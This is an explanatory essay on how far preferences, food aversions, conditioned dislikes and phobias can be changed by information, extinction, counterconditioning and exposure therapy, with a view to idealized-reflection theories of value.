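# Which human values can be changed by effort and reflection, and what this means for idealized-reflection accounts of value

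## What does it mean to say that a value can or cannot be changed?

Some of a person's preferences change easily over a lifetime, and others hardly change at all. The same person may give up a political opinion after a good argument and go on hating a harmless food for decades. Psychologists have run experiments on such changes since at least the 1930s, mostly with fears and dislikes that they first created in the laboratory. Several philosophical theories hold that what is good for a person, or what the person really values, depends on what they would want if they knew more and thought harder, so these theories need some account of which wants would survive. In this section, "value" means whatever a person likes, dislikes, fears, approves of or aims at.

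One evening in 1966, the psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, a tarragon-flavoured egg sauce that was one of his favourite foods. About six hours later he began to vomit. He then learned that a stomach flu was going around, so he "knew", as he recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), that the sauce had not made him ill. It tasted foul to him anyway, and still did 13 years later. The steak and the white plates did not bother him. According to Salon's *Sauce biarnaise syndrome* (1999), which draws on his later writing, he could eat the sauce again after about ten years. The accounts conflict, but in both his dislike lasted a decade or so after he lost the apparent reason for it.

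One man's memory of his own dinner is weak evidence on its own, but *Development of food aversions during illness* reports the same pattern in cancer patients. They develop strong aversions to foods they ate before chemotherapy, even though they are clearly aware that the treatment caused their nausea.

### Belief, expectation, valence and behaviour

"Disliking a sauce" combines four things that can change separately. A *belief* is what a person takes to be true of the object, here that a virus caused the vomiting. An *expectation* is what the person anticipates on meeting the object again, such as getting sick. *Valence* is how good or bad the object feels or seems, apart from what the person expects it to do. *Behaviour* is what the person does about it, such as scraping the sauce to the side of the plate.

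Seligman's belief changed quickly, and his expectation presumably did too, but the valence stayed. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, an essay first published in Dutch in 1980, used this case to draw the distinction. The diner avoids the sauce because it has come to taste bad in itself, and no longer because it signals nausea. Behaviour can also conflict with the rest. A polite guest will swallow a sauce he cannot stand, and a nervous flyer may board the plane with a pounding heart.

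Sometimes what we believe about a thing follows from whether we like or dislike it. The Salon writer and a stepbrother both fell ill after a family dinner of manicotti, which the stepbrother had followed with a candy bar. The writer blamed the pasta, while the stepbrother insisted that the candy must have gone bad. The two of them went on loathing the foods they had blamed, though the cause was stomach flu, which relatives who had eaten no manicotti also caught.

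Experiments on "instructed extinction" separate expectation from valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something seems. Participants typically see two pictures, one of which is followed by a mild electric shock. Soon the shock picture makes their palms sweat, and they rate it as unpleasant. The experimenter then tells half of them that no more shocks will come, and often removes the electrode as well. Luck and Lipp (2016), in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*, reviewed such studies back to 1937. The announcement usually reduced the bodily response, in some studies on the next trial, but the ratings of the picture did not change. In two of their own experiments, people who had heard the announcement still rated the shock picture as more unpleasant than the safe one, by as much as people who had not heard it. To check whether participants were only giving the answers they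 thought the experimenters wanted, Luck and Lipp described the procedure to other people and asked them to guess the result. These people guessed the reverse, that the bodily response would stay and the picture would become more pleasant.

The split between expectation and valence is imperfect. Sweating is only a rough guide to expectation, since it also rises before events that are not unpleasant. The startle blink, a reflex that grows stronger while people look at unpleasant things, ought to track valence, yet in one of those two experiments the announcement abolished the difference in startle and did not change the ratings. A newer and larger study, *Timing Matters* by Lipp, Merz and colleagues (2026; a different Lipp), trained 240 people, half of them with anxiety disorders, to associate a coloured lamp with shock. The next day some participants heard in advance that no shocks would come,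 and during that session their ratings of the lamps improved more than other people's did, so information can change valence somewhat. But ratings improved as much for the lamp that had never signalled a shock as for the one that had, and at a test the following day the groups' ratings did not reliably differ.

De Houwer, Mattavelli and Van Dessel (2019), in *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, propose that expectation and liking respond differently to the same announcement because they rest on different beliefs. Expectation depends on how well one thing predicts another, and liking depends on whether the two occurred together at all. They found that people's likes responded only to instructions about which things would appear together, while their expectations also responded to instructions about how often each thing would appear alone.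 If this is right, "no more shocks" doesn't change liking because it doesn't alter the fact that the picture once came with a shock. Similarly, news of a flu epidemic doesn't alter the fact that the sauce came before the vomiting. The difference need not come from a rational system that handles expectations and a primitive one that handles likes. The four layers therefore describe what can change separately, without settling how many mechanisms are involved.

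### Wanting something for itself

New facts easily change some desires. A man who wants the window seat for the view loses interest when he hears that the window faces a wall. His desire for the seat was *instrumental*, meaning that he wanted it as a means to something else. An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A desire can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry adds "realizer" desires, which are for things that count as an instance of what one wants rather than merely lead to it. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want to refrain from yelling at a drunk under their window, because refraining is a way of being tolerant.

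It is fairly clear how instrumental desires come and go. A person wants one thing, concludes that a second thing would make it more likely, and so comes to want the second thing too. The more useful the second thing seems, the more the person wants it. If the person stops believing it is useful, the desire loses its basis. Realizer desires work in much the same way.

Intrinsic desires are harder to explain. Psychological hedonists hold that there is only one, for pleasure, and that people are born with it. But if a sports fan can want the team to win for its own sake, we have to explain where that desire came from, since nobody is born with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith has proposed that reasoning can produce new intrinsic desires. On his view, if I believe I would want to give money to the poor were I fully rational, that belief tends to make me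 want to give. Such reasoning may well produce a new desire, but it is harder to tell whether the person then wants to help the poor for its own sake or wants to be the sort of person a rational agent would be.

Learning a fact can also change an intrinsic desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. A woman who loves sailing hears that a friend has drowned and loses all pleasure in the sea. She may have learned nothing new about sailing. The news caused the change but gave her no reason for it, or at least not the kind of reason that the blocked window gave the man who wanted the view.

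The béarnaise case belongs with the intrinsic desires. If Seligman had avoided the sauce only to stay well, the news about the flu should have ended his aversion. He avoided it because of how it tasted, and the news had no bearing on that.

### Four kinds of value

Tastes, fears, moral attitudes and broad life values all go by the name of "values" at one time or another, in rather different senses.

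A taste is a value in a minimal sense. The person likes or dislikes something, and need not think that anyone else should. A fear usually combines a negative feeling about something with an expectation of harm, and the person sees the thing as something to avoid. People often disown their fears, and someone who pays a therapist to get rid of one does not regard it as a guide to what matters. A moral attitude contains a judgement, such as that eating meat is wrong, and the person normally thinks there are reasons for it that others ought to accept. *Moral conviction* is the degree to which someone sees an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. Two people may oppose the same tax with different degrees of moral conviction, one on principle and the other because of the cost. Broad life values, such as security, achievement or care for others, are aims that guide choices across many situations.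 Researchers mostly measure these by asking people how important each one is to them, which records what people endorse and only indirectly what they feel or do.

Philosophers disagree about which layer makes something a desire. On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Other theories define desire by pleasure or by the object's seeming good, and holistic theories require only that enough of these features occur together. Dennis Stampe, who holds that to desire a thing is for it to seem good, points out that one can consistently believe something is good while it does not seem good. For example, a man with an aversion to béarnaise may know there is nothing wrong with the sauce. The choice of theory matters less for a taste, where feeling and action mostly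 agree, than for a moral attitude that someone sincerely holds but seldom acts on.

### Six ways of trying to change a preference

| Method | What it involves | Applied to the sauce |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Giving reasons for or against a judgement | Urging that a dislike born of coincidence deserves no weight |
| Information | Supplying facts | Confirming that it was flu |
| Extinction | Meeting the trigger repeatedly without the outcome once paired with it | Tasting the sauce many times and staying well |
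| Counterconditioning | Pairing a disliked thing with something pleasant, or a liked thing with something unpleasant | Earning a reward with each spoonful |
| Habituation | Meeting a stimulus repeatedly until the response declines | Smelling the sauce daily until the disgust fades |
| Practice | Repeating an action towards the object | Ordering the sauce every Friday, like it or not |

Extinction and habituation can look identical from outside, since both consist of repeated exposure. But extinction undoes, or at least weakens, a response that someone learned through an earlier pairing, while habituation needs no such pairing. For example, a loud noise startles people less the tenth time even if nothing ever followed it. *Habituation to pain* (2009) defines habituation as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", excluding cases where the senses or muscles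 have merely tired.

Repetition can also strengthen a response rather than dull it. In *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020) give the example of radio stations that play a new song over and over, after which listeners tend to like it more. They distinguish this "mere exposure" effect from *evaluative conditioning*, a change in liking caused by pairing one thing with another, as when an advertiser shows a perfume next to a famous actress. As an example of practice, they describe a task in which people push alcohol away and pull soft drinks towards themselves, which affects how much they like and consume the drinks.

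A preference is *plastic* to a method that changes it by a measurable and lasting amount, and *resistant* to a method that leaves it unchanged or changes it only temporarily. Both terms are relative to a method, and sometimes the method must be described in detail because different versions of it can have different effects. In seven experiments with 1,071 people, Hughes and colleagues first created likes and dislikes for made-up brands and Chinese characters by linking them, partly indirectly, to pictures of appetizing or disgusting food. These new preferences generally survived attempts at both extinction and counterconditioning. But they did change under one version of counterconditioning, in which the experimenters swapped the appetizing pictures for disgusting ones and vice versa.

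### How to measure a change

Claims that a method "works" often rest on a single rating taken right after treatment. Four measures describe the change more fully. *Size* is how far the preference moved, preferably relative to a comparison group. *Duration* is how long the change lasted. *Transfer* is whether it carried over to new settings and similar objects. *Layer* is what changed: belief, expectation, valence or behaviour.

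Fear researchers have named several ways a change can fail. Luck and Lipp list spontaneous recovery, in which fear returns with time; renewal, in which it returns when the setting changes; and reinstatement, in which it returns after a new encounter with the shock. Spontaneous recovery is a failure of duration, and renewal is a failure of transfer. Reinstatement also bears on duration, though it requires an event and not just time. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also fail to transfer, because it is sometimes specific to the place where it happened. Even a large change can fail if it transfers too narrowly. Salon reports that people who come to loathe one kind of alcohol can usually switch to another, which is a problem for those who have hoped to treat alcoholism by making drink disgusting.

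An experiment by Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, shows why one measure is not enough. Two groups of 24 people learned that pictures from one category, such as animals, often came with a shock, and that pictures of tools never did. One group then went through ordinary extinction. The other went through counterconditioning, in which they could win 50 cents by reacting quickly whenever a picture from the shock category appeared. Afterwards the extinction group rated the two categories about equally (5.6 for the shock category and 6.2 for the safe one), while the counterconditioning group preferred the shock category, by 7.5 to 5.4. This difference between the groups was still present the next day. Pupil width, a sign of arousal, showed a similar pattern. The response to the shock category came back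 overnight after extinction but not after counterconditioning. However, that comparison included only 15 people per group, and skin conductance showed no such difference.

The change in valence was large enough to reverse the preference, and it is known to have lasted one day. It is not known whether the change would carry over outside the laboratory, because participants did every stage in the same scanner. The experiment also did not test whether participants would seek out or avoid animals once the money stopped.

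### Why theories of the good depend on this

An *idealized-reflection account* holds that what is good for people, or what they truly value, is what they would want after some ideal process of learning and reflection. Such accounts are appealing because people want things out of ignorance or haste, and it seems wrong to say that marrying a swindler is good for someone who would refuse if they knew the truth. But hardly anyone goes through the ideal process, so applying the theory means predicting how people would change if they did. A theory that idealizes people only by giving them more facts would presumably have counted avoiding béarnaise among the things Seligman truly wanted in the 1970s, because he already knew the relevant fact and still avoided the sauce. A theory that also allowed counterconditioning might have reached the opposite conclusion, but its defenders would then have had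 to explain why earning money for looking at pictures is a form of reflection and not just training. The philosopher Richard Brandt built his version of the theory on the psychology of extinction. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, requires the same kind of prediction for everyone at once.

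## Why do food aversions persist when people know the food is harmless?

Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce is an example of *conditioned taste aversion*, which forms when an animal or a person eats something and then falls ill. Even rats and garden slugs acquire it. Psychologists know a good deal about how these aversions form but less about how to end them.

### How a taste aversion forms

In a typical experiment, a rat drinks water with a new flavour, such as saccharin. The experimenter later injects the rat with lithium chloride, a salt that upsets the stomach. After the rat recovers, it drinks much less when offered the same flavour again.

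A single pairing of a flavour with illness is enough to create an aversion, which is unusual in conditioning. In most kinds of conditioning, a gap of more than a few seconds between the signal and the event also makes learning much harder. Yet rats connect a flavour with an illness that begins hours later, and Eelen mentions a record of 24 hours. The rat must be relating its illness to a memory of what it drank, because according to Eelen, experiments firmly ruled out the simplest alternative, that the flavour lingers in the mouth until the nausea starts.

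Aversions form far more readily to new foods than to familiar ones. A rat that has often drunk a flavour without harm is slow to turn against it, an effect called latent inhibition. Seligman nonetheless developed an aversion to béarnaise, an old favourite. People also turn against meat, eggs and cheese more often than chance would predict. In *Development of food aversions during illness*, the psychologist Ilene Bernstein suggests that this may be because such foods have a strong smell as well as a taste.

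Which signals an animal learns to avoid also depends on the kind of harm that follows. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Some of the rats then received X-rays or a poison, which made them ill, while others received an electric shock. When the experimenters later tested the flavour and the light-and-noise separately, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavoured water, and the shocked rats avoided only the bright, noisy water. Since both groups had met the same signals, the difference had to come from how each kind of signal was matched with each kind of harm.

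Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment, using the size and taste of food pellets as the two signals, and got the same result. The effect has held up. Eelen thought the original study important but its method rather weak, and *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* describes important controls that the study lacked and later experiments added.

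It is less clear why taste aversions form. Natural selection may have given animals a special mechanism for linking tastes with illness, or taste aversion may follow the general rules of learning, with some unusual parameters. Eelen leaned towards the second view, partly because of an experiment in which rats first learned that a black cage came before nausea. When the experimenters later added saccharin to the cage, the rats did not learn to avoid saccharin, perhaps because the cage already predicted the nausea. If the link between taste and illness were inborn, the earlier training should not have blocked it so easily.

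On either view, the learning seems to need little thought. Bernstein cites experiments in which rats acquired aversions even though they were under complete anaesthesia while the poison took effect. It is hard to see how news about a flu epidemic could influence a process that works in an unconscious rat. Human aversions form under similar conditions, though not necessarily in exactly the same way.

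### Distaste and danger

It is hard to justify making people sick for an experiment, so in 1978 Bernstein studied children whose cancer treatment would make them sick anyway. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes the study. Some children ate Mapletoff, an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, before chemotherapy that causes nausea or vomiting. Others played with a toy before the same kind of treatment. A third group ate the ice cream before chemotherapy that does not upset the stomach.

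Weeks later, the children who had eaten Mapletoff ice cream before getting sick preferred playing with a toy to eating it again, while those in the other groups ate it happily. In a follow-up, months after the single pairing of Mapletoff with sickness, Bernstein offered a choice between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, Hawaiian Delight. All the groups ate about the same amount in total, but the children who had been sick after Mapletoff avoided that flavour, which rules out a general loss of appetite or a dislike of all ice cream. Bernstein later got similar results with adults.

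People can, however, avoid a food without disliking its taste. In 1982 Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin surveyed people with food allergies, all of whom avoided the foods that harmed them. Bernstein reports that people whose allergy caused nausea said they disliked the taste, while those who got hives or mouth sores liked it as much as ever and wished they could eat the food. If their allergy were cured, the second group would presumably eat it again. Pelchat and Rozin concluded that nausea is what makes people dislike the taste of a food rather than only avoid it as dangerous.

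Knibb, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *No unique role of nausea attributed to eating a food*, suspected that this result came from how people were asked. When they asked British students to name a food they disliked, the students blamed nausea and vomiting more than other symptoms, much as Americans had 20 years earlier. The researchers then asked members of the public to list their symptoms first and name the foods they blamed, and asked about dislike only on a later occasion. This time, nausea did not stand out from other symptoms. When people remembered more precisely that nausea had followed the food, and the food was more likely to have caused it, fear of the symptom was more common than dislike of the taste. Knibb and colleagues suggest that people share a belief that nausea makes them dislike foods, and that they fill in their memories to match.

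This is a serious objection to Pelchat and Rozin's claim about nausea, since both studies relied on what people remembered. It is less serious for the idea that an aversion can change the taste itself, because there is evidence for that from rats, which have no theory of the body. Yiannakas and Rosenblum (2017), in *The Insula and Taste Learning*, describe recordings from the taste region of the rat brain. Saccharin normally produces a different pattern of activity there from quinine, which is bitter. In rats that had learned to avoid saccharin, the response to saccharin came to resemble the response to quinine, then shifted back after extinction.

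### How long aversions last, and whether the truth helps

Garb and Stunkard (1974), in *Taste Aversions in Man*, surveyed 696 people and found that a single illness could produce an aversion that lasted for many years. Stomach or bowel illness accompanied the start of the aversion in 87% of cases. Aversions were most common between the ages of 6 and 12, when 30% of people had one, and the figure fell steadily to 6% after 60. This might mean most aversions eventually fade, but older people may also have forgotten theirs or grown up eating differently.

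Knowing that something else may have caused the illness does not prevent an aversion. *The acquisition of taste aversions in humans with eating and drinking disorders* (1983) describes a survey in which people usually blamed the food or drink for their illness, but in at least a third of cases admitted that something else might have caused it. Davidson and Riley, in *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, likewise expect a diner who falls ill after trying a new dish to blame it, even when aware of other possible causes.

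These surveys do not show whether people who learn the true cause get over an aversion sooner than people who never do. Testing that would require comparing the two groups, ideally with people randomly assigned to learn the cause. The closest evidence comes from studies of instructed extinction, in which telling people that the shocks were over mostly did not change their dislike of the picture. Eelen suggests why learning the true cause might have little effect. If asked why he was sick, Seligman will say that he had the flu. He reaches that answer by reflecting on the event afterwards, and such reflection may follow different rules from the original experience of eating the sauce and falling ill.

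Aversions also last because people who dislike a food stop eating it, so they never have the experience that might weaken the dislike. In the 1983 survey, eating the food again without getting sick appeared to reduce aversions more than the passage of time did. People with mild aversions are presumably the most likely to try the food again, which may explain some of the difference. But the result agrees with experiments on rats, in which repeatedly tasting a flavour without harm weakens the aversion.

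Extinction does not erase the aversion. Yiannakas and Rosenblum describe it as new learning that competes with the old. A rat's aversion can return in the same ways that fear does, and a rat that has lost an aversion relearns it faster than other rats learn it for the first time.

What people believe about a food can make them dislike it. Batsell and Brown (1998), in *Human Flavor-Aversion Learning*, compared ordinary aversions with "cognitive" ones, which people acquire without any illness, from feeling disgusted or hearing something unpleasant about a food. But beliefs seem better at putting people off a food than at bringing them back to it.

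### Looking, watching and tasting

Bosman, Borg and de Jong (2016), in *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, compared several ways of undoing a new disgust. For 37 minutes, 133 female first-year psychology students at the University of Groningen watched pictures of pea soup and of a sausage roll. Pictures of one food alternated with clips of a woman vomiting, and pictures of the other with clips of someone making glass. The students rated each food from 0 to 100 for disgust, willingness to eat it and how positive it seemed. Electrodes on the face recorded the muscle that wrinkles the nose in disgust and the one that draws the brows together in displeasure more generally. The vomiting clips greatly reduced how much the students liked the food paired with them and how willing they were to eat it, and raised disgust and the muscle response by smaller amounts.

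The researchers then divided the students into four groups:

| Group | Students | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 35 | They went straight on to extinction |
| Tasting | 33 | The experimenters asked them to take a bite of each food |
| Watching someone eat | 33 | They saw a film of a student eating the foods while using her phone |
| Watching someone not eat | 32 | They saw the same student using her phone beside the untouched foods |

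After this, everyone went through 15 minutes of ordinary extinction, in which the food pictures appeared again and again without any film.

Looking at the pictures made the students somewhat more willing to eat the food and made them like it somewhat better, but they still found it clearly more disgusting than the other food. Those who had also tasted it were 18.5 points more willing to eat it than those who had only looked, and they rated it 14.6 points more positively. Neither film produced a reliable gain of this kind.

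The later results are less clear. A day later, the tasting group's lead in willingness had shrunk to 7.6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. After a week, the lead was 9.5 points, and the tasting group's disgust ratings were 9.2 points lower than those of the group that had only looked. Students who had watched a film of someone else eating gave disgust ratings 12.7 points lower than the group that had only looked, although the film had made no reliable difference on the day they saw it.

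These results are all ratings. At the end of the first session, the experimenters again asked everyone to take a bite of each food, and about the same share did so in all four groups. Bosman and colleagues point out that students may feel obliged to eat what a researcher gives them, which could have hidden a difference. In every group, the students' facial muscles still responded more strongly to the food from the vomiting film. Tasting changed the students' valence ratings, but not their behaviour or facial reactions.

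Each student rated two photographs of each food, and the statistical tests also appear to treat these ratings as coming from 266 people instead of 133, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The gain in willingness straight after tasting is probably large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the differences at one week may not be, since most of them only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

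Bosman and colleagues explain the results by the function of disgust, which is to protect against germs and poisons. Someone who fears a shock can tell when the shocks have stopped, because nothing hurts. But germs and poisons are invisible, so looking at a food many times gives little evidence that it is clean. Eating it and staying well gives much better evidence. Bosman and colleagues claim only that the students felt disgust, not that they believed the soup was contaminated. On their account, humans evolved a feeling that is so hard to change by looking because they needed to avoid contamination they couldn't see.

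The safety account is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Students who bit into a sausage roll learned that it was safe and also that it tasted good, so the taste might have reduced their disgust. The film of someone eating gave evidence of safety without the taste, and it had little effect that day. It may have reduced disgust a week later, which would fit the safety account better. The experiment also began with a disgusting film, so no student had to overcome an aversion to a food that had once preceded their own illness.

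### Do learned dislikes wear off?

Bosman and colleagues' finding that looking left much of the disgust in place bears on a long dispute about evaluative conditioning. A liking or dislike that came from a pairing ought to fade once the pairing stops, but it does so only in some experiments. Vanaelst, Spruyt and colleagues contrast two early results in *Extinction of likes and dislikes*. In a 2000 study, showing the stimuli alone five times made no significant difference to newly acquired likes. In a 2003 study, people's feelings about a picture that had signalled a shock went from dislike back to neutral. A meta-analysis that Hughes and colleagues cite found that, on average, these preferences shrink after extinction but remain substantial.

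Hughes and colleagues pooled their experiments on made-up brands and Chinese characters and found that extinction had almost no effect on people's preferences. The differences were 0.02 and 0.06 standard deviations, both well within what chance could produce. But people formed those preferences through an indirect task involving key presses, so the result may not apply to preferences formed by simple pairing.

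Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure liking. An earlier study found extinction only when people rated the stimuli both before and after seeing them alone. *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) followed this up in two experiments with 2,181 people. It found no sign of extinction on the Implicit Association Test, which infers liking from how quickly people sort things together with good or bad words. Ratings fell only when people had already rated something before the extinction phase, no matter what they had rated. This suggests that some apparent extinction is a change in how people answer the question, not in how much they like the thing.

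Attention may also affect whether aversions persist. Vanaelst and colleagues showed 96 students striped patches that differed in the number and tilt of their stripes. For some students, the number of stripes predicted whether a pleasant or an unpleasant photograph would follow; for others, the tilt did. The students then sorted the patches, which now appeared without photographs. Those who sorted by the feature that had never predicted anything lost part of their new likes and dislikes, while those who sorted the patches as pleasant or unpleasant lost none. The researchers suggest that each time people notice their reaction to something, the reaction acts as another pairing and maintains the dislike. If so, someone who tastes béarnaise while checking whether it is still revolting may be undoing the benefit of tasting it. But food aversions are far removed from striped patches, and the study's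 indirect measure of liking showed only a hint of the same pattern.

Pairing the disliked thing with something pleasant (counterconditioning) seems to work slightly better than presenting it alone (extinction). Jozefowiez, Berruti and colleagues (2020), in *Retroactive interference*, noted that earlier human studies typically had 24 to 33 people per group, which gives at best an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They ran larger experiments, the first with 217 students, in which letters and symbols flashed by with pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Counterconditioning reduced the acquired liking or disliking more than extinction did, by about 0.2 standard deviations. But extinction was generally better at reducing people's estimates of how often the symbol and the photograph had appeared together.

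It is unclear whether counterconditioning also works better than extinction for disgust. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which it did, but Bosman and colleagues describe earlier attempts to use it against disgust as largely ineffective. They suggest that a reward can make a disgusting thing seem less bad even though people still take it as a sign of contamination.

Food aversions are fairly responsive to eating the food again but largely resistant to information. A man who wants to enjoy béarnaise again would therefore do better to eat it, ideally at a good dinner while absorbed in conversation, than to remind himself that flu made him ill. The evidence for this advice comes from studies of rats, surveys and students' reports about soup and sausage rolls, so it is only moderately strong. There is even less reason to expect the facts alone to cure him.

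### Making drinkers sick on purpose

One bout of illness can put someone off a favourite sauce for a decade, so making people ill might also put them off alcohol. *Taste aversion*, a textbook page, describes how researchers in 1983 put a substance that causes sickness into several eggs and left them for crows to find, after which the local crows stopped eating eggs. The page also mentions a therapy that tries something similar with people, making them sick when they drink or smoke. Garb and Stunkard hoped that a better understanding of taste aversions would improve such treatments for alcoholism and obesity.

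An advantage of the treatment is that it does not require deceiving the patient. He knows that the drug made him vomit, not the whisky, but chemotherapy patients develop aversions to food even when they know that their drugs caused the nausea. Aversions to alcohol also seem to arise by accident. In two surveys, between 57% and 65% of college students reported a food or drink aversion, compared with 38% of a sample of all ages. Bernstein suggests that students' first experiences of getting drunk may partly explain the difference.

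Other findings about taste aversion are less encouraging for this treatment. Familiar tastes are the hardest to turn into aversions, and a heavy drinker has drunk whisky hundreds of times without vomiting soon afterwards. A patient who develops an aversion to one drink can still drink others. Tasting a drink without getting sick also weakens the aversion, so every drink the patient keeps down makes the treatment less effective. And a person who is dependent on alcohol has a strong reason to try it again, unlike the diner who hates béarnaise.

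Evidence from crows and accidental illnesses is weak support for a treatment. A patient may come to find whisky disgusting and still keep drinking, so showing that the aversion forms isn't enough. Good evidence would come from trials that randomly assign patients to the same care with or without aversion sessions, then record how much they drink over the following months.

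## How far can exposure therapy remove a phobia?

Therapists who treat phobias try to remove an aversion rather than create one, and dozens of randomized trials have tested how well they succeed. A *specific phobia* is a persistent fear of an object or situation, such as spiders, heights or needles, that is out of proportion to the danger and interferes with ordinary life. About one person in 13 has a phobia, according to a 2022 article for UNSW Sydney by the university's psychologists Bronwyn Graham and Sophie Li. The standard treatment is *exposure therapy*, in which the patient repeatedly faces the feared thing in safe conditions without running away.

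### One session with a spider

In *Generalization of beneficial exposure effects to untreated stimuli from another fear category*, Kodzaga, Dere and Zlomuzica (2023) used a version of a one-session treatment devised by the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst. Participants start by looking at a house spider in a glass from a metre and a half away. The experimenter performs each step first, and the participants copy it. They move closer, put their hands on the jar, open it, and watch the spider crawl around a plastic container. Then they touch the spider with a pencil, a thick glove, a latex glove and finally a bare fingertip. In the last of the 14 steps, the spider walks across their bare hand. Participants rate their fear from 0 to 100 and repeat each step until the rating falls to 30 or below. The session ends when they have finished all the steps, or after two hours.

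Kodzaga and colleagues gave this session to 24 people who feared both spiders and heights, while 26 similar people waited. Everyone took an approach test twice, about a week apart, and the treated group took the second test the day after the session. Participants scored 0 if they refused to enter the room with the spider and 13 if they moved it into a jar.

| Measure | Treated group | Waiting group |
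|---|---|---|
| Approach to the spider (0–13) | 5.3 → 9.2 | 4.9 → 5.5 |
| Fear at the closest point reached in the first test (0–100) | 56 → 20 | 59 → 52 |
| Unrealistic beliefs about spiders (0–100) | 25 → 12 | 27 → 27 |

Behaviour, feeling and belief all changed. On the second approach test, the groups differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychological treatment. But the average treated person still stopped well short of the end and rated their fear at 47 at the closest point they reached. The test also used the same spider in the same room, so it gives little evidence about reactions to a different spider at home. Earlier studies cited by Kodzaga and colleagues did find that the benefit carries over to other spiders, and in one case to cockroaches.

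The treatment may also have reduced fear of heights, which it never addressed. Participants climbed a church tower before and after, again scored from 0 to 13. The treated group's score rose from 7.5 to 9.8, and the waiting group's from 7.6 to 8.8. Kodzaga and colleagues conclude that the benefit spread to heights, but the groups' final scores on the tower did not reliably differ. The waiting group had no substitute treatment, so the treated group may just have been bolder the next day after spending two hours succeeding at something frightening.

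### How many people recover?

Graham and Li's team combined 67 studies of exposure therapy, with 1,758 adults and children. Fear and avoidance fell greatly whether patients had one session or several, and the team found no significant difference between the two formats right after treatment or at follow-up. On average, a single session took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and several sessions took 5 hours in total.

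These results come from comparing the same patients before and after treatment, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (2008) avoids this problem by pooling 33 randomized trials. Exposure had large effects compared with no treatment, and did better than placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. Placebos also did better than no treatment, so some of the benefit of any treatment comes from expecting to improve.

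The 2008 analysis found that several sessions improved scores on questionnaires about the phobia slightly more than one session did. Most trials that directly compare the two are too small to show which works better. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* lists six such trials in adults, each with between 28 and 55 participants. *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)* (Wright, Tindall and colleagues, 2022) reports a national trial in children that was designed to test whether a single session was meaningfully worse, and found that it was not. Any advantage of longer treatment is probably small.

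Patients who faced the real animal or situation did better at the end of treatment than those who imagined it or saw it in virtual reality, but this advantage had disappeared by follow-up. Perhaps the people who had only imagined spiders caught up once they met real ones, or perhaps the others lost some of their gains. The pooled results fit either explanation, but they show that a test on the last day of treatment may not predict well how patients will be doing months later.

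An effect size measures how much the average patient improved, not how many recovered. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, reports that up to 90% of patients improve by a clinically significant amount and that most gains last for a year, but that longer-term outcomes need more research. The 90% is the top of a range, and people can improve greatly and still have a phobia. *Specific phobias*, a review, warns that exposure might be less effective in the long term than researchers once believed.

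Recovery rates also depend heavily on what counts as recovery. In *Implications of a New Theory of Disuse*, Lang, Craske and Bjork (1999) describe a two-year study of people treated for panic disorder. The treatment looked highly effective when it ended, but only 20.6% of patients were free of panic and nearly free of anxiety about it at both 3 and 24 months, had no attacks during the second year, and sought no further treatment. This figure does not apply to phobias, because panic disorder is harder to treat than a fear of spiders, but few phobia studies have used such a strict standard.

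### A rule that predicts erasure

On the simplest theory of learning, a treated fear should not come back. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one thing predicts another. As Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, the learner compares what happened with what it expected, and then moves its expectation part of the way towards what happened:

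new strength = old strength + learning rate × (outcome − old strength)

Suppose a bee has stung a girl in the garden, and her expectation that a bee will sting her is now 1. The outcome is 1 if a bee stings her and 0 if it does not, and her learning rate is 0.3. After one harmless bee, her expectation falls to 1 + 0.3 × (0 − 1) = 0.7. Each harmless bee removes 30% of what is left, so her expectation is 0.49 after two bees, 0.17 after five and 0.03 after ten. Under this version of the rule, only another sting could bring the fear back.

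### How fear comes back

Fear does come back, however, through spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement.

In spontaneous recovery, extinguished fear returns with time alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers extinguished rats' fear of a signal for shock and tested them up to 14 days later. The rats spent the interval in their home cages, and the longer they waited, the more fear they showed. If extinction had erased the fear, waiting should have made no difference.

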